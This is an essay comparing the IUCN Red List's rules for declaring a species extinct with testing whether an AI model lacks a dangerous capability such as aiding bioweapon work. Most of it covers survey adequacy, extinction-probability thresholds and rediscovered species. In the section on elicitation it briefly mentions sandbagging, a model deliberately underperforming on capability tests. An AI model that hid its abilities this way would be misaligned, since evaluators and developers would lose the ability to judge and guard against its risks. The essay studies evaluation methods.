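# Can the IUCN's rule for declaring extinction be applied to dangerous AI capabilities?

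## What it means to call a species or an AI capability absent

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, a worldwide register that grades species by their risk of extinction. Assessors may list a species as Extinct only when adequate surveys have failed to find it and no reasonable doubt remains that the last individual has died. People who test artificial intelligence for dangerous abilities face a similar problem. When they try to get a model to do something harmful and it fails, they have to decide whether the model is incapable of doing it or whether they tried the wrong way.

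The slender-billed curlew, a migratory bird that bred in western Siberia and wintered around the Mediterranean, is a recent example from conservation. *IUCN Red List 2025*, an article on that October's update, reports that the bird had been missing since 1995 when IUCN declared it extinct, so IUCN waited thirty years before treating its absence as extinction.

For AI, suppose a company has trained a new language model and wants to know whether it could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The company's testers write two hundred questions of the kind a working virologist has to answer in the lab, and the model gets them all wrong. The company wants to release the model next month, so it cannot spend thirty years finding out whether the model has this capability.

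Both searches found nothing, but that result depends partly on how people searched. Someone who visits a marsh in the wrong month will not see a migratory bird, and a model that could answer a question well may answer badly if the question is poorly worded.

### The Red List and its categories

IUCN began listing species by extinction risk in the early 1960s. In the 1980s its Species Survival Commission asked the zoologist Georgina Mace to lead work on a more objective and consistent method, as Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues recount in *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (2026). IUCN adopted the resulting numerical criteria in 1994 and revised them a few years later. The criteria have not changed since 2001, though the guidelines for applying them have been updated 16 times. By December 2026 the list covered 180,090 species, of which 50,633 counted as threatened, according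 to Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026).

The IUCN Red List has nine categories. Two of them record a lack of knowledge: Not Evaluated, for a species not yet assessed against the criteria, and Data Deficient, for one that assessors examined but knew too little about to classify. The other seven run from lowest risk to extinction: Least Concern, Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered, Extinct in the Wild (surviving only in captivity, in cultivation or well outside the former range) and Extinct. "Threatened" covers Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered, which assessors assign using numerical thresholds. For example, a species qualifies as Critically Endangered if it has fewer than 50 mature individuals, or if its calculated chance of vanishing from the wild within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, is at least 50%.

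Extinct differs from the other categories on that scale because it rests on a record of searching. Its population threshold is zero, and nobody can count zero directly. In its guidelines, IUCN (2019) presumes a species Extinct when "exhaustive surveys in known and/or expected habitat" have failed to record an individual. The surveys have to cover the whole historic range, at the right times of day and year, over a period that suits the species' life cycle.

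IUCN only presumes that a species is extinct, and it sometimes has to reverse a listing. Doreen Fräßdorf (2026), in *IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct*, describes a tiny snail from Lake Dojran, on the border between North Macedonia and Greece, that IUCN listed as Extinct in 2000 after several failed searches. A few empty shells attributed to it were found in 2009 and 2012. In July 2026 IUCN moved it back to Critically Endangered because of these shells, although no one has yet confirmed a living animal.

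Since 2008 the guidelines have let assessors tag a Critically Endangered species as Possibly Extinct, abbreviated CR(PE). A tagged species is still Critically Endangered, because the tag is not a tenth category.

### Dangerous capabilities and elicitation

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could contribute to serious harm. The usual example is substantial help in making a biological weapon. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of an international conference on AI safety, also gives the example of substantial assistance to malicious users who are conducting cyberattacks. The term covers what a model could do for the right user with the right equipment, which may be very different from what it usually does. A model that declines every question about pathogens can still be capable of helping someone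 make a biological weapon. Developers need to know whether a model has a dangerous capability because they are supposed to take specific steps, such as adding safeguards, if its measured abilities cross a risk threshold.

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance on a task. In the virus example, the testers who got two hundred wrong answers would start by reading them. The model may have refused because it was trained to, in which case they would need a version without that training, or it may have given correct answers in a format that the grading software did not recognise. If the answers really were wrong, the testers could reword the questions, add worked examples, let the model search the literature or run code, give it more computing time, or let it try each question fifty times and count the best attempt. They could also train it further on similar questions, to see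 whether a little training brings out an ability that no prompt had. This last method is powerful, but with enough training the testers would be teaching the model the ability instead of finding it, much as a survey team that released curlews into a marsh before counting them would be adding to the population it meant to measure.

Under-elicitation is testing that leaves a model performing below what it could do. Because of it, a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. The score alone can't show which, because an incapable model and faulty grading software can both produce a zero. A model may also deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. This has no equivalent in birds, though many birds hide.

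Song and colleagues define validity as how well an assessment tool measures what it is supposed to measure. They think good standard tests of AI capabilities are hard to build because research benchmarks do not capture the complexity of the real world. A failed test of a dangerous capability can understate the danger, because a real attacker may have months, several models and a skilled friend, none of which the test includes. A high score may also overstate the danger, because a real attacker has to handle glassware and buy reagents, and a model that answers written questions well may help less with those tasks than its score suggests.

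In both fields, one success is much stronger evidence of presence than one failure is of absence. One well-documented curlew sighting shows that curlews survive, and one complete, correct protocol nearly proves that a model can write one, though the model could have been lucky or the grader lenient.

### Default, burden and standard

Arguments about absence tend to confuse the default, the burden of proof and the standard of proof, which are easiest to tell apart in a criminal trial. The default is the position that holds if nobody brings any evidence, and here it is that the defendant is innocent. The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence against the default, which falls on the prosecution. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be, and a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The three can vary separately. A civil court also puts the burden on the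 party bringing the case, but it accepts a lower standard, the balance of probabilities.

IUCN presumes that a missing species is still living until someone shows otherwise. The burden of proof falls on the assessors who want to list it as Extinct. They must set out the evidence for and against extinction, describe the searches, and give the date of the last confirmed record. The evidence must leave no reasonable doubt that the species is extinct, which is, at least in wording, the standard of proof used in criminal courts.

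A worked example in IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025) shows how strongly the default affects a listing. An unnamed island bird was known from two specimens from 1851 and one observation from 1905. By 1970 people thought it was extinct. Then islanders reported that it might still exist, and in 1972 an experienced bushman reported three birds. The two places where it may survive are popular with birdwatchers, who would probably have seen it if it were at all numerous. Because they haven't found it, IUCN concludes that there are fewer than 50 mature birds, but not that there are none, and lists the species as Critically Endangered.

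People go wrong when they settle only one of the three questions and think they have settled them all. We can tell little about how careful a company is from its default alone. Suppose one company presumes that every new model is dangerous until shown otherwise, but lets its own staff run the tests and accept one afternoon of failed attempts to elicit a dangerous capability as sufficient evidence of absence. A second company presumes its models harmless and places the burden of proving otherwise on outsiders, but promises to act on any credible sign of trouble. The second company could be the more careful of the two if outsiders have enough access to its models to find such a sign.

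A person can also adopt a default without believing it. A judge who presumes innocence may privately think that the defendant did it. Presumption and belief can differ in the same way throughout the Red List, and this is the point readers most often misunderstand.

### What Possibly Extinct means

IUCN uses the tag "possibly extinct" for species that are, "on the balance of evidence, likely to be extinct", with a small chance that some individuals survive. The 2019 guidelines recommend the tag once the estimated probability of extinction reaches one half. In ordinary English, the phrase is weaker and suggests that the species might be gone but probably isn't.

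The Northern Territory Government's *IUCN categories*, an Australian explainer, describes the tag as one for species that may be extinct but have not been surveyed enough to establish their absence. This is accurate but omits that the species is probably extinct, so someone who read only this description could reasonably think the tag means that nobody has looked very hard.

One of the species that IUCN tagged in July 2026 is *Stankovicia baicaliiformis*, a freshwater snail from Lake Ohrid in North Macedonia and Albania. Pollution and silt have been damaging its habitat, and repeated surveys have not found it since 2003, as Fräßdorf reports. The snail is probably extinct, but it is still listed as Critically Endangered and counted among the threatened species because, if it still exists, there are probably fewer than 50 mature individuals.

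To list a species as Critically Endangered, assessors have to name a criterion that it meets. For many long-missing species that they think are probably extinct, the only criteria that fit are those for very small populations. IUCN tells assessors to use these criteria, which implies an estimate of fewer than 250 or fewer than 50 living adults, but it concedes that nobody can know whether that estimate is correct.

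To estimate how many species have died out, however, IUCN tells researchers to add up each species' probability of extinction. Where no better figure is available, a species tagged Possibly Extinct counts as 0.70 of an extinction. The Lake Ohrid snail could therefore add 0.70 to the estimated number of extinctions even though it appears as a living species in extreme danger on the list that conservation funders consult.

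Assessors deliberately separate what they believe from how they act. Protection and money usually go elsewhere once people think a species is extinct. If the species is still alive, they have made the error of false absence (declaring absent something that is present), and the loss of protection may kill the last survivors. Being 70% sure that a species is extinct is enough for a statistic, but not for a declaration that could have this effect. Governments and donors decide what to protect, while IUCN only supplies the grade, but it does so knowing how they will use it.

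### The proposed correspondences

For the Red List's rule to be useful for AI, each of its parts needs an AI counterpart. The table lists a candidate for each part and an assumption the pairing depends on. The mapping is a hypothesis, and some rows seem more plausible than others.

| Missing species | AI model | What the pairing assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Dangerous capability | Presence is a yes-or-no matter in both cases |
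| Known and expected habitat | Test conditions: prompts, tools, computing time, further training | Evaluators can say beforehand where the capability would show |
| Targeted survey (a search designed to find one particular species) | Elicitation aimed at one capability | More effort makes a find more likely, if there is something to find |
| Sighting, nest or shell | Successful or partly successful answer | Observers recognise what they have found |
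| Drained lake, introduced predator | Training data without the relevant subject | Knowledge of causes can make up for gaps in the search |
| Critically Endangered (Possibly Extinct) | Precautionary classification | Keeping protections in place is affordable while doubt remains |

The comparison between surveys and elicitation seems the strongest, and the one between habitat and test conditions seems much weaker. A survey team can map a snail's historic range and say what share of it they have walked, but nobody has mapped all the prompts and tools that a user might try.

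The comparison in the last row also holds only in part. Precautionary classification means applying the safeguards for a dangerous capability because testers have not ruled it out, even though no one has shown that it exists. The resulting action resembles the one taken under CR(PE), but the beliefs behind it may differ. Assessors use CR(PE) for a species they think is probably gone, whereas a developer may take precautions with no firm view, or while suspecting that the capability is there. Such a model looks more like a Data Deficient species that someone has decided to protect anyway, and IUCN tells assessors to use Data Deficient only when there is no alternative.

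The top row also depends on the unstated assumption that whatever is being looked for was once present. For every species on the Red List, there is evidence that it was once alive. Even *Eupithecia ogilviata*, a moth that IUCN listed as Extinct in July 2026, is known from one specimen, collected on the Azorean island of Faial in 1903. The presumption that a species is still present starts from that evidence. There is no such evidence that the model that failed two hundred virology questions ever had the ability its testers are looking for, and it may never have had it.

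## How the Red List moves a missing species to Extinct

Nobody doubts that the Christmas Island shrew once existed. Mongabay's *Christmas Island shrew officially declared extinct* (2025) quotes European naturalists who visited the island, an Australian territory near Java, in the 1890s and wrote that "this little animal is extremely common all over the island". In the early twentieth century a ship accidentally brought in black rats in bales of hay. The rats probably carried a parasite that wiped out two native rat species and killed most of the shrews. After 1900 people recorded the shrew only four times, twice in 1958 and once each in 1984 and 1985.

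In 2016 IUCN assessed the shrew as Critically Endangered (Possibly Extinct), and in October 2025 it moved both the shrew and the slender-billed curlew to Extinct. The procedure is hard to apply to the shrew because it is small, secretive and active at night. A failed search for it is weaker evidence of extinction than a failed search for a flamingo would be.

### What a survey has to cover

IUCN defines an exhaustive search by the ways a search can go wrong, and assessors have to show that the surveys avoided each of them. IUCN does not specify how many years, visits or traps are enough.

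People may have looked in the wrong habitat. The last survivors of a species may live somewhere that nobody thought worth checking while it was common. The formal definition of Extinct requires surveys in "known and/or expected habitat", so an assessor who read it literally could search only where the species had already been recorded, but IUCN asks in its guidelines for surveys in all known or likely habitat.

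Searches may also have covered only part of the species' historical range. The oloma'o, a Hawaiian thrush, had its last well-documented sighting in 1980, and later surveys of most of its former range found none. But *Going or gone* (Butchart, Stattersfield and Brooks, 2006), a paper on how to classify birds that have probably died out, noted that nobody had recently surveyed the remote Oloku'i Plateau, which could still have held some birds.

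The timing of searches also matters, by hour, season and year. Several searches since 1912 had failed to find the Guadalupe storm-petrel, a seabird that bred on a Mexican island. Butchart and colleagues still thought it too early to call the bird extinct, partly because it comes to its colonies at night, when it is hard to detect, and partly because other storm-petrels survived on the same island.

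Finally, the search must last long enough for the species' life cycle and life form. A plant can survive for years as buried seed, so one summer without flowers is weak evidence that it is extinct.

An AI developer could describe an adequate elicitation effort in the same way. It would list the reasons a capable model might have failed and show what the testers did about each, instead of reporting how many hours they spent.

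The searches for the shrew meet some of these conditions better than others. *The decline and current status of the Christmas Island shrew* (Meek 2000) describes surveys at 15 sites in 1997 and 1998, using box traps, pitfall traps and tubes that collect hair from passing animals. The surveys ran for 17 months and totalled 4,150 trap nights (one trap set for one night is one trap night), an average of about eight traps a night for the whole island. Australian recovery plans in 1997 and 2004 prompted further targeted searches, though the shrew may already have been extinct. According to The Conversation's *Australian endangered species*, the searchers used pitfall traps, remote cameras and bat detectors, which they thought might pick up the shrew's high-pitched squeaks.

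Wildlife surveys done on the island for other purposes could have found a shrew. In *Should the Christmas Island shrew (Crocidura trichura) be considered extinct?*, Woinarski, Tiernan and Legge (2023) list the survey methods as audio recording, camera traps, spotlighting, ink cards that record footprints, and examination of cats' gut contents. They also point out that most recent sampling was not designed to find this species.

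The four-decade duration was good, and so was the timing, since traps and recorders can stay out all night. The weak point is that these methods might have missed a shrew that was there. For example, a camera set at the height of a cat may not detect an animal the size of a thumb.

### Weighing the evidence for and against

A failed search is only part of the evidence that a species is extinct. Butchart and colleagues wanted a more accurate count of recent bird extinctions, because IUCN's caution kept some birds off the list of extinct species even though they had almost certainly died out. They listed the evidence assessors should weigh for and against extinction, and IUCN later adopted both lists almost unchanged.

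The evidence for extinction includes severe threats, such as heavy hunting, the loss of most of the habitat or the arrival of new predators. It also includes traits that make a species vulnerable, such as flightlessness or a tiny range, and recent surveys that didn't find the species but seem adequate for that kind of species. If the species was seen recently, a well-documented decline also counts.

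Assessors have more reason to doubt that a species is extinct if the fieldwork was limited or badly timed, or if the species is hard to find or identify. They also consider any reasonably convincing but unconfirmed local reports, whether suitable habitat remains, and whether close relatives have survived similar threats.

Assessors using this framework judge where the species belongs on a continuum from Critically Endangered through Possibly Extinct to Extinct, without adding up points. The longer the species has been missing, the less supporting evidence they require. The hooded seedeater, for example, was known from a single specimen collected more than 180 years earlier. Habitat destruction in the area had not been exceptionally severe, but Butchart and colleagues tagged the bird as Possibly Extinct because someone should have noticed such an easily identified species in all that time.

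A long absence was not always enough to list a species as Extinct. The Nicobar sparrowhawk was last definitely recorded in 1901 but stayed in the much lower category of Vulnerable, because observers confuse it with another hawk and few people had looked for it. The Táchira antpitta, a Venezuelan forest bird last recorded in 1956, stayed in Endangered despite recent failed searches, because suitable habitat remained in a large national park.

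Butchart and colleagues tested the framework on 40 Critically Endangered birds that might already have been extinct. Most had gone unseen for more than ten years, and a few had disappeared more recently, after well-documented declines in tiny populations. They tagged 15 as Possibly Extinct, one only in the wild, and left the other 25 as Critically Endangered. Including the tagged birds raised the number of extinctions in the last quarter of the twentieth century from nine to 17.

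The trial showed that the framework could sort species, but not that it sorted them correctly, because nobody had an independent list of which of the 40 were actually extinct. Butchart and colleagues concede that deciding how strong the evidence is remains "necessarily subjective". But the framework lets readers see what the assessors considered and object to a particular part of it.

The threats to the shrew are strong evidence that it is extinct. Besides the parasite, feral cats, yellow crazy ants and wolf snakes arrived on the island, and miners cleared much of the forest. But shrews are hard to detect, so some could have survived unseen.

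The shrew went unrecorded for almost sixty years before it turned up in 1958, and it had been missing for only forty when IUCN listed it as Extinct. The time since the last record would therefore have been stronger evidence of extinction in 1957, when the shrew was still alive. By 2025, people had searched much more and the island had more animals that could kill a shrew, so the case for extinction has to rest on those two facts.

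### Two models and two thresholds

Since 2019, IUCN has strongly recommended that assessors estimate the probability of extinction, P(E), for any species that they suspect has died out or that nobody has recorded since the last assessment.

Assessors use two models to estimate the probability that the species is extinct. The Records and Surveys Model uses the dates and reliability of past records and the quality of later searches. The Threats Model uses how severe the threats were and how much of the species' range they reached. Assessors may use other methods if they are based on the same factors.

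IUCN recommends tagging a species as Possibly Extinct when the probability that it is already extinct, P(E), is at least 0.5, and listing it as Extinct when P(E) is at least 0.9. *Inferring extinctions III* (2017) bases these thresholds on a comparison between the consequences of declaring a living species extinct and those of continuing to list an extinct species as living.

A threshold of 0.9 seems low for "no reasonable doubt". If the estimates are accurate, one in ten species that only just reach it is still alive. IUCN allows for such mistakes when it estimates how many species have died out. By default, it counts each species listed as Extinct as 0.95 of an extinction, and each one tagged Possibly Extinct as 0.70.

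However, both models have to clear the threshold, because IUCN recommends using the lower result when the two differ substantially and are about equally uncertain. A species that scores 0.97 on records and surveys but 0.80 on threats, for example, gets only the Possibly Extinct tag. To be listed as Extinct, a species therefore needs both extensive failed searches and a recorded threat that seems severe enough to have killed it off.

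Assessors enter a lowest plausible value, a best estimate and a highest plausible value for each input, so each model also produces a range. If both ranges lie entirely above 0.9, the case for Extinct is strong. If both lie entirely below 0.5, assessors should treat the species as surviving.

Cases are harder when one model is much more uncertain than the other. Assessors may then give more weight to the more precise model. As a guide, IUCN suggests a weighted average, with each model's weight set to either 1 divided by the width of its range or 1 minus that width.

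The choice can matter. For an invented species, suppose the Records and Surveys Model gives 0.96, with a range from 0.69 to 0.99 (a width of 0.30), and the Threats Model gives 0.86, with a range from 0.80 to 0.90 (a width of 0.10).

- With weights of one divided by the width, the average is (0.96 × 3.33 + 0.86 × 10) / 13.33, or about 0.885. The species is Possibly Extinct.
- With weights of one minus the width, it is (0.96 × 0.70 + 0.86 × 0.90) / 1.60, or about 0.904. The species is Extinct.

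Two careful assessors could therefore follow the same guidance on the same evidence and disagree about the listing. IUCN describes its thresholds as "guidelines, rather than rules", so it would presumably expect the assessors to argue the point in words.

Assessors sometimes have reason to override the calculated probability of extinction, P(E). The Records and Surveys Model treats sightings as independent, but a publicised sighting can lead less experienced observers to believe that they have seen the same bird. The model then counts one doubtful report several times, which makes P(E) too low.

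IUCN had few tests of the thresholds to cite when it published them in 2019. *Which bird species have gone extinct?* (2018), from a team led by Butchart, applied six methods, each with a range of thresholds, to 61 bird species that were extinct or might be, and compared the results with their existing Red List categories. This is a useful check on consistency, but the existing categories were themselves expert judgements, so agreement does not show that either is right. The only other tests IUCN could cite covered a small number of amphibians and invertebrates. Akçakaya and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the methods still need work before assessors can use them for a wider range of species.

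IUCN issued a new version of the guidelines in March 2024. According to IUCN (2024), the revision resulted from consultations with experts on climate-change modelling. The new version keeps both the tag and the two models.

Woinarski and colleagues used the Records and Surveys Model to estimate a 96.3% likelihood that the shrew is extinct. That is well above the threshold, but they stress how uncertain the estimate is, because nobody knows how likely each method was to detect a shrew. It also comes from only one of the two models, so it meets half of IUCN's test. The part of the Red List assessment that Mongabay quotes gives the argument from threats in words, not as a probability. The few shrews that survived the parasite were "likely to have been highly vulnerable" to the cats, ants, snakes and clearing that followed.

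In its announcement of the listing, *The latest ups and downs on the Red List* (2025), IUCN's Small Mammal Specialist Group, which submitted the reassessment, wrote that extinction can be hard to prove for such a cryptic species but that it had assessed the shrew as Extinct "on the balance of evidence". That is also the weaker standard used for Possibly Extinct, the tag the shrew was losing. The choice of phrase is a little puzzling, even though a short news item may not use exact wording and 96.3% is far more than a bare balance.

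### What assessors write down, and when they look again

IUCN asks assessors to explicitly justify every Extinct listing and every use of the tag. Along with the summary of the evidence and the account of the searches, they have to publish or submit the spreadsheet with their estimates and the resulting probabilities.

The spreadsheet may be the most useful part of the file. A critic who thinks the assessors overrated camera traps can lower that one estimate, rerun the model and see whether P(E) still reaches 0.9. Without the spreadsheet, the critic and the assessors could only disagree about whether the searches seemed good enough.

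IUCN prefers that assessors review every tagged species every five years but does not require it. The shrew waited nine years for its review, from 2016 to 2025. Staffing may contribute to such delays. Akçakaya and colleagues say the Red List depends on thousands of largely unpaid scientists and a small, overstretched central unit.

The interval between assessments matters because the Possibly Extinct tag is supposed to be provisional. A new survey may raise P(E), the estimated probability that the species is extinct, above 0.9, or a credible sighting may lower it below 0.5, but the listing doesn't change until someone reassesses the species.

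### Where "exhaustive" is a matter of judgement

No survey of a wild place is literally exhaustive, because there is always somewhere else to look, so in practice assessors use a weaker word. Butchart and colleagues wrote that a species should not count as Extinct until "adequate" surveys have failed to find it, and IUCN's list of evidence refers to surveys that are "apparently adequate". IMERSS's *IUCN extinction criteria*, which deals with species that disappear from one area, describes working out how much evidence "exhaustive", "expected" and "appropriate" require as a major challenge.

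The 2024 guidelines use other words of this sort for species known only from the place where someone first collected them. If people have searched there and at "a reasonable number of other potential localities", and the population is estimated at no more than 50 adults, the species is Critically Endangered. If searches have found nothing since the first specimen and there are threats in the area, Possibly Extinct or Extinct "may be appropriate". An assessor has to decide what number of localities is reasonable, and another assessor with more money for fieldwork might choose a different number.

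Some evidence suggests that an assessor's background affects their judgment. Current Conservation's *Understanding how experts classify species as extinct* describes a study in which expert assessors chose between imaginary cases. They paid most attention to the amount of data, the time since the last sighting and how far the population had declined. The weight they gave to the amount of data depended on their experience with the Red List. Choosing between imaginary species is easier than signing a real listing, so the study may not capture how assessors behave when a mistake has consequences. But if experience changes what people count as enough data, it probably also changes what they count as an exhaustive search.

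The models let others inspect some of this judgement, but they still depend on it. The 96.3% figure for the Christmas Island shrew required an estimate of how likely a pitfall trap or sound recorder was to detect a shrew if one was there. Nobody can measure that directly, because there are no known shrews to test the equipment on. Researchers can test it on related species elsewhere and hope that they behave the same way.

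Assessors also have to decide when to stop searching. In 2023 Woinarski and colleagues named methods that might improve the chance of finding a surviving shrew: testing for traces of its DNA in the environment, using trained detector dogs and refining the audio recordings. If assessors read "exhaustive" strictly, they would have to wait for all of these, and by then there would probably be a newer method to try. Woinarski and colleagues also observed that most of the existing conservation work for other species on the island would benefit the shrew if it is still alive. A mistaken listing would therefore do less harm than it would to a species with its own reserve and budget, though the definition of an exhaustive survey doesn't mention the harm a mistake could do.

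## Why conservationists presume survival, and the argument for presuming extinction

The main reason conservationists presume that a missing species survives is that giving it up by mistake can harm it. They usually illustrate this danger with the Cebu flowerpecker, a small forest bird found only on Cebu in the Philippines.

### The Romeo error on Cebu

The Cebu flowerpecker was always scarce. Dutson, Magsalay and Timmins recount in *The rediscovery of the Cebu Flowerpecker Dicaeum quadricolor* (1993) that a nineteenth-century collector who took 282 birds on Cebu got one flowerpecker, and a later collector got five in about six weeks. The last record dates from 1906, when little of the island's forest was left. Between 1947 and 1956 the ornithologist Rabor led collecting work on Cebu, failed to find the bird, and concluded that deforestation had wiped it out. Later lists of extinct birds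 included it.

In February 1992 Timmins climbed Mount Manunggal, where a satellite map showed the largest area of forest left on Cebu. He found no forest on the summit, but he had noticed some trees about three kilometres further down, across the valley, in an area the map marked as deforested. He walked over and watched two birds, probably Cebu flowerpeckers, for 15 minutes. In December another party saw a male, a female and a juvenile there from all angles, which settled the identification of a species that had not been recorded for 86 years.

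The whole patch covered less than two square kilometres, with perhaps ten hectares of tall, closed forest. Villagers were still clearing it, and Dutson and his co-authors thought it could disappear within five years.

Rabor had reasoned that a forest bird cannot outlive its forest, which was sensible, but a little forest remained. Rabor wrote off the flowerpecker and eight subspecies, all of which lived only on Cebu. By 1993 people had found two of these nine birds alive and possibly a third, and the other six were probably extinct. The reasoning seems to have been right about most of the birds, but it was still a bad reason to stop looking for them.

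In 1998 the ornithologist Nigel Collar called this kind of mistake the Romeo error. According to *Romeo error*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the phrase comes from a 1974 book by Lyall Watson about living people mistaken for dead. In Shakespeare's play, Romeo finds Juliet drugged, believes she is dead and kills himself. When she wakes and sees him, she kills herself too, so his mistake causes the death he thought had already happened.

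Conservation money does not go to species that people believe extinct, which Butchart and colleagues think is justified, so a surviving species gets none if people mistakenly believe it is extinct. Scheffers, Yong and colleagues explain in *The World's Rediscovered Species* (2011) that while people believed the flowerpecker was extinct, few looked for it, nobody protected it, and what remained of its forest deteriorated. It got protection only after it was rediscovered.

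It is hard to say how much of the damage the mistaken belief caused. The patch lay inside a national park that gave it little or no protection, so villagers might have gone on cutting even if everyone had known about the bird. Cases where the Romeo error ended in extinction are also hard to find, because if people give up on a living species and it then dies out, the record looks the same as if they had been right.

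Botanists made a similar inference about Centinela, a ridge in western Ecuador that became a standard example of plants dying out along with a single forest. Mongabay's *Extinction or just unseen* (2026) reports that later surveys of nearby forests repeatedly found plants once thought to live only on the ridge, sometimes within hours of starting a targeted search. Fragments of the ridge's own forest also survive.

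### Trust in the label

Conservationists also worry about their credibility. Biologists declared the Philippine bare-backed fruit bat extinct in 2002, but five were caught in nets on the island of Negros the next May, according to ConservationBytes' *Ghost extinctions* (2012). If such mistakes happened often, people would stop believing declarations of extinction. Butchart and colleagues call this "crying wolf", and The Conversation's *When is a species really extinct* suggests that the loss of credibility may matter more than the lost protection. Rediscoveries also make news, and some readers may conclude that scientists have exaggerated the extinction problem.

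This is plausible, but none of these writers measures how much a reversal reduces trust. Some people might trust a list more when they see its maintainers correct it.

Mistaken rediscoveries can also be embarrassing. In 2005 ornithologists announced that the ivory-billed woodpecker survived in Arkansas, on evidence that included a four-second video. Other ornithologists disputed the claim in several journal articles, and nobody has confirmed the bird's survival since. Scheffers and colleagues cite the woodpecker as a case where conservationists spent substantial sums on a species without proof that it was there.

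### Reversing the presumption

In 1987 the biologist Jared Diamond published an article in *Conservation Biology* titled *Extant unless proven extinct? Or, extinct unless proven extant?* The second rule would treat a species that nobody had seen for a set time as extinct until someone found it. The burden of proof would fall on anyone who claimed the species still existed.

The main argument for reversing the rule is that caution about declaring extinction makes the official count too low. The Alaotra grebe, a nearly flightless bird, lived around one lake in Madagascar. Fishing nets drowned it, introduced fish ate it, and it interbred with a more common grebe. The last confirmed records were from 1985, and in 2006 Butchart and colleagues thought it was "in all probability" extinct, but the Red List still counted it as living. Including birds like this one nearly doubled the researchers' count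 of late twentieth-century extinctions.

The gap is wider for land vertebrates as a whole. A team led by Tom Martin of the Wild Planet Trust counted 562 species missing for so long that the team called them lost, compared with 311 declared extinct since 1500 (SFU News, 2022). If half of the lost species are extinct, the true number of extinctions is nearly twice the official one.

The other argument for presuming extinction is that a fund that pays to search for an extinct bird has less to spend on a living one. In The Wildlife Society's *Extinct or not, hundreds of unseen species remain lost*, Martin sees merit in both positions, because a cautious rule protects trust in the label, but the list of lost species keeps growing and living species could use the money. Presuming extinction would also give people who care about a species a reason to look for it.

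IUCN can correct much of the undercount without reversing the presumption of survival, because its extinction estimates already allow for species tagged Possibly Extinct. But only 75 of the 562 lost species had the tag, so the correction excludes the other 487 until someone reassesses them.

The reversed rule does worst with species that nobody has looked for. Scheffers and colleagues found that 153 of the 351 rediscoveries they collected were the first records since the species was originally described. Many of these species had never been properly searched for, so their absence from the records was little evidence of extinction, but the reversed rule would have called them extinct. It would also demand the most new fieldwork in the tropics, where biologists have done the least and where most rediscoveries happen. Scott, Ramsey and colleagues, who modelled searches for Hawaiian forest birds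 and the ivory-billed woodpecker, argue instead that nobody should call a species extinct until the search effort gives high confidence that it is absent.

### How often missing species come back

Missing species come back often enough to support the presumption of survival. In *Correlates of rediscovery and the detectability of extinction in mammals* (2011), Diana Fisher and Simon Blomberg of the University of Queensland listed every mammal that scientists had declared extinct since 1500 or had flagged as missing in a paper. *Back from the Dead* (2010) reports that 67 of the 187 species on the list, or 36%, had turned up again. The average gap was 52 years, according to The Daily Beast's *A third of extinct mammals still alive*, and the Bahian tree rat turned up after 180 years.

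Headlines said this meant a third of extinct mammals are alive, which is misleading. Many of the 187 had only been reported missing, so 36% is not the share of formal Extinct listings that were wrong. But some of the 120 species still missing may be alive, so the true share of survivors could be higher than 36%.

Missing mammals that had declined because of habitat loss were much more likely to reappear than those that had declined because of hunting, disease or introduced predators. Fisher explains in Australian Geographic's *A third of ‘extinct’ mammals are alive* that many species were "more flexible than we realised". An animal that loses its habitat may survive by moving to another, but hunters and introduced predators such as rats follow it there. The Malabar civet, a cat-sized Indian carnivore, lost almost all of its riverside forest and went unseen from 1929 until 1987, when it turned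 up in a cashew plantation.

Fisher looked separately at where people had found the missing mammals. According to ConservationBytes, 60% of the new records came from the outer half of the species' known range, and only 5% from the place where someone had last seen the species. These results seem useful for search teams, though the 5% is partly a selection effect, because a mammal that still lives where people last saw it is less likely to go missing.

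Species that disappeared in the twentieth century were also nearly three times as likely to be rediscovered as those that disappeared in the nineteenth.

The Christmas Island shrew declined because of disease and introduced animals, and species that decline for those reasons are seldom rediscovered. But small mammals tend to stay missing for longer before someone finds them, so the shrew's absence is weaker evidence of extinction than a larger mammal's would be.

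Scheffers and colleagues went through 4,991 articles and websites and recorded each rediscovered amphibian, bird or mammal species whose finders said it had been missing worldwide. They found 104 amphibians, 144 birds and 103 mammals over 122 years, or about three species a year. The species had been missing for an average of 61 years, with a range of three to 331.

Scheffers and colleagues collected only species that someone had found again, so their survey cannot give the chance that a missing species will return. This may also explain why their results seem to conflict with Fisher and Blomberg's. Fisher and Blomberg thought that species with large ranges were the most likely to return, while about 95% of the species that Scheffers and colleagues recorded had small ranges. Both can be true if most missing species have small ranges, because those species could then make up most of the rediscoveries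 even if each one was less likely to return.

Experts had considered 106 of the 351 species extinct. Most of these judgments were individual scientists' opinions, not IUCN listings, but IUCN has made the same mistake. The survey names three frogs that IUCN had considered extinct before people found them in 2009 and 2010.

*What factors influence the rediscovery of lost tetrapod species* (2024) describes a newer database of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals that nobody had recorded for at least ten years. It contains 856 species that were still lost and 424 that had been rediscovered, according to Mongabay's *We're losing species faster than we can find them, study shows* (2024). The rediscovered species make up about a third of the total, which is close to Fisher and Blomberg's figure, although this project included more kinds of animal and used a looser definition.

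### What repeated searches add

The odds that a missing species survives should depend on how thoroughly people have searched for it. Scheffers and colleagues report that moderate search effort is associated with more mammal rediscoveries, though most of the rediscovered mammals had never had an adequate search. More than 20 surveys have failed to find the thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, a marsupial predator that Tasmania's government paid people to kill. In Scientific American's *Which Lost Species May be Found Again*, one of the researchers behind the 2024 database says the thylacine is probably extinct, along with more than 200 other lost species that people have searched for thoroughly. That is about a quarter of the species still lost.

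Extinction is hard to separate from poor searching in these data because the same trait can affect both. Large mammals, for example, are easier to hunt and easier to find. Tamsin Lee and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Extinct or still out there* (2017), using data on 99 mammals and a method from medical trials. In a trial of a drug for a deadly disease, some patients recover and the rest eventually die of it. Researchers estimate both the share who recover and how long the others live. For missing mammals, the method uses time until rediscovery instead of time until death. Extinct species are never rediscovered, just as patients who recover never die of the disease.

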